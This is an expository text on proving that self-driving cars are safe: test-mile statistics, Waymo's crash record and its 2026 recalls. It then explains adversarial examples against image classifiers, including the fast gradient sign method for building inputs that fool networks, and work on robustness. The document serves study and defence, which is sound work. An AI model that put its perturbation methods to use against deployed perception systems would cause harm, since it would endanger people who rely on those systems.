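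A regulator could instead accept a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. The fleet would have to show only that it is not worse than human drivers by more than some small margin. That may take fewer miles if the fleet is actually better than human drivers.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft two decades earlier, as in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in civil aviation is at most one in a billion flight hours. By the failure-free formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig.

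Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate the failure rate from how failures become rarer as programmers correct faults, but they also need an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates. The other shortcut is to have separate teams each write a version of a program and to multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates without the testing the shortcut was meant to avoid. The same objection applies to a car with two neural networks whose developers claim that both will almost never miss the same pedestrian.

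Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question through prediction. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and treats all rates as equally likely, will after n clean miles give the next m miles the following chance of being clean:

P(next m miles clean) = n / (n + m)

After 275 million clean miles, the chance of another clean 275 million is therefore only one half. A 95% chance that the next 10 million miles will be clean requires 190 million clean miles first. A clean record supports confident predictions only over distances much shorter than the record, but a successful fleet will drive many times its test distance.

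Road vehicles have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 270 deaths per billion hours, while the target for an aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing cannot come close to demonstrating the aviation target, but a fleet of several thousand cars can drive 275 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that combining tests with other kinds of evidence helps, but not enough for the most demanding targets. Such a combination could matter more for road vehicles, because testing comes closer to their target.

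### Counting what the engineers knew beforehand

The failure-free formula leaves out everything engineers know about a vehicle before road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge without exaggerating it.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody has. An assessor who picks a convenient distribution may build in optimism without noticing. The conservative method requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε", where ε is the rate the engineers were aiming for. It then uses whichever distribution fits that statement and gives the lowest confidence after the test.

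For a clean test and a target rate r above ε, one can find the worst distribution by reasoning. The 90% has to lie at or below ε, and it gains least from a clean test if it lies exactly at ε. The remaining 10% does most damage just above r, where the vehicle is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record. If θ is the confidence before the test, Bayes' rule gives

confidence after n clean miles = θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−rn))

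Take the human death rate as r and a tenth of it as ε. The distance needed to reach 95% confidence then depends on θ as follows:

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Clean miles needed for 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior confidence in the vehicle's safety reduces the test miles needed by almost three quarters. With 50% prior confidence, however, the assessor needs more than the 275 million miles given by the simple formula, because that formula does not account for how plausible it was before testing that the vehicle was dangerous.

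The last row shows the method's weakness. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test, so the safety claim is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. Those reasons have to come from the design: how the developers chose the training data, what a proof covers, and which safeguards limit the effect of a wrong output. Design evidence and road miles can therefore support each other, and excluding a class of failures by design would reduce the miles needed for the rest. But if the 90% confidence is only a hopeful guess, 76 million miles are too few.

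A fatal crash makes the calculation more pessimistic. The worst distribution could now place the favourable 90% at a failure rate of zero, which the crash has ruled out, so none of the prior confidence would remain. To prevent this, the assessor also has to specify the lowest failure rate that any car could have.

### What a software update does to the record

Since retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, the count of clean miles strictly starts again at zero with each release.

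A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks collects 24 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that each version's death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. At this pace, no version would reach 275 million miles.

Developers who count miles driven by the old version as evidence for the new one are assuming that the new version is no worse. This is often reasonable, since most updates correct known problems and are tested in simulation first, but the assumption needs separate evidence. If an assessor is 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update did no harm, confidence in the new version should be at least 85%, because the 5% and 10% doubts could add up. A second update of the same kind lowers that minimum to 75%. Miles driven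 with the latest version can then raise confidence again.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with updates by modelling the trend in how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. They fitted several reliability growth models to 51 months of data. They then compared each model's forecasts with what happened next and corrected for its past errors, rather than trusting any single model. The forecasts are useful for planning tests, but they concern take-overs, which are far more frequent than deaths.

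### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars operate at level 4, with no one behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way, according to Waymo, up from just over 220 million at the end of March. That fits the company's stated pace of about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 69 weeks, compared with 12.5 years in Kalra and Paddock's estimate.

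Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, which covers all crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |

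Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. Among the main crash types, front-to-rear collisions improved the least, with Waymo counting 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

The crash counts come from reports that companies must file under a Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police reports and traffic volumes from the counties where the service runs, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city.

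They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver involves only one Waymo vehicle. Nationally there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's rate with the crash rate would make Waymo look worse than it is.

The researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raise the human injury rate to compensate, which favours Waymo. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag comparison contains no such correction and shows an 82% reduction, so Waymo's lower rate does not depend on it.

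Serious-injury crashes are much rarer. A 95% reduction, equal to 55 fewer crashes, implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of three is consistent with an underlying average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

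### An outside comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones.

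The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and cases with the automation off, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all companies. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation. At the human crash rate, the same distance would have produced about 200.

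This judgement may be somewhat wrong, but not by enough to overturn the result, because the difference would disappear only if the researchers had missed about two thirds of the relevant Waymo crashes.

The results for individual cities are less settled. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes, so both may be right. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Much of the variation in Waymo's reductions between cities therefore comes from the benchmark.

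IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports from the companies and on driverless mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other operators do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and added that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

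### What the record leaves open

The most important gap concerns deaths, because Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes. It includes them in the category of serious injury or worse without a separate count. At the national rate, human driving over 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance could prove little. This comparison is crude, since the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. If Waymo's cars were 80% less deadly than human drivers, it would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence.

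Waymo's lower injury rate does not establish that its death rate is also lower. The human figures imply one death for every 71 reported injuries, and if the same ratio held for Waymo, deaths would have fallen along with injuries. The especially large reduction in serious injuries is encouraging. But the ratio comes from human crashes, and driving software could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare weakness at high speed, where a crash is more likely to kill.

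Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that people make, but human drivers' crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

Critics could also object to the benchmark, since the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Some of the reduction in injuries may be because robotaxis travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to be hurt. That does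 not explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it.

Two limits are harder to overcome. First, Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases because each release alone has too few for a statistical comparison. The company argues that researchers do the same for other safety technologies and that recent miles make up most of the total. The result is still an average over many versions, so a developer needs separate evidence for the version now on the road. Second, the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven comparatively little and where some of the most serious problems of 2026 appeared.

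### Behaviour that came to light in service

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and could then lose control. As an interim remedy, the company restricted the cars' ODD to keep them off such roads when flooding was likely. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

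A perception test would not have exposed this problem, because the car had detected the water. The mistake lay in what it did next.

The next recall concerned construction zones on freeways. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributed this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May and that he thought he and his fiancée would die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

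Waymo stopped freeway trips, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed the trips on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

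On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that there had been incidents in May and that they had recurred after corrective measures. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but continued to operate on surface streets. The ban will stay in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

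Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of them concerning closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The other November recall, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car obeyed an officer, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less established source, reports that the officer had waved the car to a stop on 8 May, cross-traffic blocked the car's view, and the car moved into an intersection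 that looked clear. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

An earlier recall also raises doubts about updates. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had already received new software by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. An assessor who assumed that the update had solved the problem, and so added the miles driven before and after it, would have been wrong.

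### How many vehicles, and what caused it

The recalls cover largely the same cars, so adding up the vehicle counts would give a false total.

| Recall | Vehicles | Driving systems covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation, capable of driverless operation |
| Freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway operation |
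| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Manually directed intersections (November) | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

The four numbers add up to more than 16,000, but each November recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488. The June recall covers only one generation of the system but slightly more units than the May recall, probably because it includes systems produced up to 19 May, a month after the May recall's cutoff. NHTSA acknowledged the 3,791 units in one letter to the company (NHTSA, 2026) and the 3,871 in another (NHTSA, 2026). News reports rounded these figures to "more than 3,000" and "nearly 3,900".

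Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so it could carry out a recall by changing the cars' software or restricting their routes, without sending them to a workshop or involving any customer.

The May and June filings don't mention a neural network, and neither do the press accounts of the two November recalls. Both filings leave the field for the cause of the defect empty, so they also don't show whether it was a software fault or a functional insufficiency. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could describe a network that misread the cones, but it could equally describe an outdated map or a rule that required more evidence before treating a lane as closed.

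### A low crash rate and the absence of a behaviour

After the California ban, Waymo stressed that the incidents on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV based its decision on cars repeatedly entering places where people were working. These accounts are compatible because a fleet can have a low crash rate and still show unintended behaviour.

A crash rate is an average over all the miles a fleet drives. If 13 cars enter construction zones and hit nobody, the rate stays the same. Even a serious crash would hardly change an injury record that already contains around 180 crashes. But a single incident disproves the claim that a car never enters a closed lane in a given set of conditions, and no number of miles without an incident can prove it. A developer might also exclude one behaviour completely and leave the crash rate almost unchanged, because that behaviour was never a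 common cause of crashes.

Crash rates do matter to people on the road. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile declined. Whether Waymo's cars reduce injuries in the city depends on how their rate compares with that of the drivers they replace. There is strong evidence that their rate is lower on surface streets.

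The average is less informative about the risk to a road worker behind a row of cones, partly because robotaxis do not make mistakes independently. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three near Burlingame in November. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next usually doesn't, but all the cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, so they may all react to the same cones in the same way.

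Grouped failures also weaken the failure-free test. If failures come in groups of three on average, the same number of failures occurs on only a third as many separate occasions, so a clean record is more likely to be luck. The required distance therefore triples, from 275 million to about 825 million miles.

Miles are a poor unit for measuring this danger because most of them contain no construction zone. A developer could count closures instead. By the same rule of three, 300 closures without an incursion would show with 95% confidence that the car enters fewer than one closure in a hundred, provided that the closures differ enough to count as separate trials. That result would be more relevant to the DMV's question than another 100 million miles of city driving, but it would apply only to closures like those 300. A slightly different arrangement of cones or lights might still lead the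 car in.

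## Why a wrong answer can lie next to a right one

A very small change to an input can turn a network's right answer into a wrong one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network classified every altered photograph in their illustration as an ostrich. They named such inputs "adversarial examples".

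### The size of a change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, scaled here so that 0 is dark and 1 is fully bright. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three numbers per pixel and 150,528 in all. Let x be such a list, c* its right class, and p(c | x) the probability that the network assigns to class c. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give two conditions for a change d to produce an adversarial example:

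arg max_c p(c | x + d) ≠ c*  and  ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The first condition means that a wrong class now has the highest probability. The second keeps the change small by limiting its size, ‖d‖, to at most ε (epsilon).

Measuring the size requires a norm, a rule that condenses 150,528 separate changes into one number. Most researchers use one of these two:

L∞ norm: ‖d‖∞ = maxᵢ |dᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖d‖₂ = √(Σᵢ dᵢ²)

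The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the L∞ norm is 0.004 and the L2 norm is 1.52. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. This second change is much larger than the first by the L∞ norm but smaller by the L2 norm.

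Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can give a large norm, even though nobody would notice the change. Conversely, a change with a small norm can alter the right answer. If a distant pedestrian is 5 pixels wide and 15 high, and differs from the background by 0.1 in each colour, a change with an L2 norm of 1.5 is enough to erase the pedestrian and make "road" the right answer. The two conditions don't rule this out, so researchers have to choose ε small enough that the right answer stays the same. The usual L∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and 4/255 for the photographs of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

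### The first searches

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong class l, the task was to

minimise ‖r‖₂  subject to  f(x + r) = l  and  0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here r is the change to the image, and f(x + r) is the network's answer for the changed image. The last condition keeps every pixel value between dark and fully bright. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class l, varying the weighting to find the smallest change that still produced the answer l.

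The search succeeded for every image tested, on every network. The networks included AlexNet, an influential classifier of photographs, and several small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

Random noise is much less effective at causing errors than changes chosen for that purpose. On the digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, yet 51% of the answers were still right.

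A change tailored to one network can also mislead another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They made adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1. A second network with a different layout, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of these images, and a third, trained on the other half, misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3%. Without the enlargement, the error rates of the second and third networks were 26% and 6%.

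The researchers also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that any change grows that much. A small product would have guaranteed that no small change could alter the answer, so such bounds are one starting point for proofs about networks.

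### Many small pushes in one direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a classifier much simpler than a neural network has the same weakness if it has enough inputs.

Take a classifier that multiplies each of 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "pedestrian" and a negative one "road". Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let each value change by 1/255. Someone who knows the weights can lower each value with a positive weight and raise each value with a negative one. Every change then pushes the score down by a tiny amount, and together they lower it by

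150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If each value instead goes up or down at random, most of the pushes cancel out. The standard deviation of their sum is

√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015

The two changes are exactly the same size in both norms, but the aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs.

Suppose an image has a score of 2. In logistic regression, a standard classifier of this kind, that corresponds to an 88% probability of a pedestrian. The aligned change lowers the score to −3.9 and the probability to 2%. A random change typically alters the probability by less than half a percentage point. To make the score negative, its effect on the score would have to be 131 standard deviations from the average, and the chance of that is below one in 10^3,700.

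To cancel a score of 2, about 67% of the changes must push it in the right direction. With random changes, 50% do, give or take about 0.13 percentage points, so random tests will almost never find this error. A directed search finds it at once, even if it gets some of the signs wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that, for n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the aligned change has an effect of ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ norm stays at ε. In practice this growth is slower, because classifiers with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If all the weights are equally large, their size does not affect the aligned change's advantage over random changes. This advantage falls from 388 to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve. At the resolution of a 1920 by 1080 camera, it is about 2,500 for equally large weights.

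A deep network has no single weight for each pixel value, but for very small changes it behaves almost like a classifier that does. The slope of the loss with respect to a pixel value takes the place of the weight. Training already calculates such slopes for the parameters, and the same procedure yields them for the pixels. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which has become the textbook illustration because it takes a single step:

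d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss for image x with correct label y and parameters θ, and ∇ₓ J lists its slopes, one for each pixel value. The method changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but the change easier to see, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*.

A step of 0.007 was enough to change a photograph classifier's answer for an ImageNet picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger step of 0.25 for the MNIST digits, which are nearly black-and-white and remain readable after the change. A logistic regression that had told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This high confidence is a problem for any safety mechanism that relies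 on a network to report low confidence when it is wrong.

Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks gave little protection against adversarial examples. The group misclassified 91.1% of the images designed to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one. Adding random noise to the training images, of the same size as the adversarial changes, was no better, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on the adversarial examples themselves reduced the error rate to 17.9% against this one-step attack.

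### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Random noise can still be informative, because a network misclassifies some noisy images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates the frequency of these mistakes to the distance to the nearest one.

Picture all possible images as points in a space with one dimension for each value. Somewhere in this space is a boundary, with right answers on one side and wrong ones on the other. Assume that the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance D from a correctly classified image. Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part also has standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The noisy image crosses the boundary if this part exceeds D, so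 the error rate m under noise determines the distance:

D = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with noise of s = 0.1 the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise itself is much longer because it also has components in all the other directions. Its typical length is s·√n, or about 39 for an image with 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by less than a sixth of a brightness step, while the noise alters each value by about 25 steps and is visible as grain.

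Making the errors rarer moves the nearest one away only slowly, as the formula shows for the same noise:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise is longer by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 104 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

A network that fails on one noisy image in a million has a 99% chance of passing a test with 10,000 of them. Its nearest error is only about twice as far from the original image as that of a network that fails on one in a hundred. To push the nearest error out to a distance of 1, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10^23, which no test could confirm.

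The calculation assumes that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged and that the boundary is flat, which it is not in real networks. To see how much the curvature matters, Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They looked for the noise level at which 1% of the noisy images led to errors, and used a multi-step version of the gradient method to search for the nearest error. For most images, the results were close to the prediction.

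In one ImageNet example, adding noise with s = 0.08 to a picture of a panda produced the answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. For a different wrong class, the search found an error at only 0.024. The formula therefore gives the right scale but doesn't guarantee that no error lies closer. Errors can also lie farther away than the formula predicts. One MNIST network trained on adversarial examples became more robust to small changes but no better at handling noise.

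A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. It applies to the noisy images rather than the original one. If the error rate under noise is m, at least half of the noisy images lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. Errors are as far away as possible when the boundary is flat. For the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distances were already close to this limit. Better training therefore cannot move errors much further from noisy images unless it also lowers the error rate under noise.

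This helps explain why adversarial examples exist. In a space with so many dimensions, even if a network gets only a small fraction of noisy inputs wrong, some input it gets wrong lies close to the original.

### Competing explanations

The geometry doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive, and researchers still disagree about the reason. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that wrong answers form tiny pockets scattered among the right ones. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are infinitely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. That rarity would explain why ordinary test images almost never fall into a pocket. They said they didn't know how often adversarial examples occur.

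Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image step by step in the gradient-sign direction and found that once the answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a long stretch. This result is evidence against the idea that wrong answers lie only in small, isolated pockets. The researchers attributed the wrong answers to near-linearity, meaning that networks respond to small changes much as a weighted sum does. Developers choose building blocks such as the ReLU partly because this property makes training easier.

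The success of a method that takes a single straight step supports this view, and so does the way errors transfer between models. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network was less linear along the path from an image to its adversarial example than in random directions. The strict version of the explanation, in which both images lie within one linear piece of the network, is wrong.

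Others look to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces itself. Several theoretical papers proved that any classifier with some errors must have errors near most inputs, though mainly for simple artificial data. Salvatore and colleagues recently proposed a version that they could test on real networks. They collected images to which a network assigns a class with more than 90% probability, and measured in how many directions these images vary, using the participation ratio

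(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the main directions. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. The images that a standard network assigns to that class have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and most of them look like pure noise to a person. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it comes close to every other image, including every dog.

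Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. The correlation may come partly from the sampling method. The search for each image starts from random noise and stops as soon as the probability exceeds 90%. In a fragile network, a small change to the noise is enough, so the resulting images vary in almost as many directions as the noise itself.

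A third group of explanations locates the cause in the data. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. They formalise this for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that assigns a number to each image:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

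robustly useful: E[ min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + d) ] > 0

E is the average over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the most damaging small change to the input. Training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will learn both kinds.

In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a standard network classified it as "cat", and then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the researchers gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that the visible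 shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so the changes that made a network answer "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

A second experiment instead used training images filtered to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was itself considerably robust. The explanation also accounts for the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features.

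Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that this explains every case. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

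The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence for any of these explanations, because it directly tests a surprising prediction. Its result is also compatible with much of the other explanations: fragile features can explain which directions a network is sensitive to, and the arithmetic of many inputs explains why small changes in those directions add up. The cause matters to developers because it affects how much accuracy a remedy loses. Removing a bug doesn't reduce accuracy, but a network that has to ignore useful features will make more mistakes on ordinary images.

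### How robust image networks are now

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the limit ε, including no change at all. Testers cannot try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had a measured robust accuracy of 51.31% against a common attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

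*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack. In a copy of the ranking from late 2020, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under attack. Four networks from papers that proposed defences scored below 2% under attack, and the best network in the ranking scored 65.87%.

The best CIFAR-10 network in the ranking now reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, as reported by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. That is a gain of less than ten percentage points in robust accuracy since 2020. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 robust networks in the ranking (all but two from the first row below) with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture, to find out what robustness costs:

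| Dataset and largest change | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

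For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture for the comparison, so the exact losses on the CIFAR datasets are uncertain. The ImageNet figures are based on exact matches. The ranking he used contains no networks published after 2024, so newer ones may do better.

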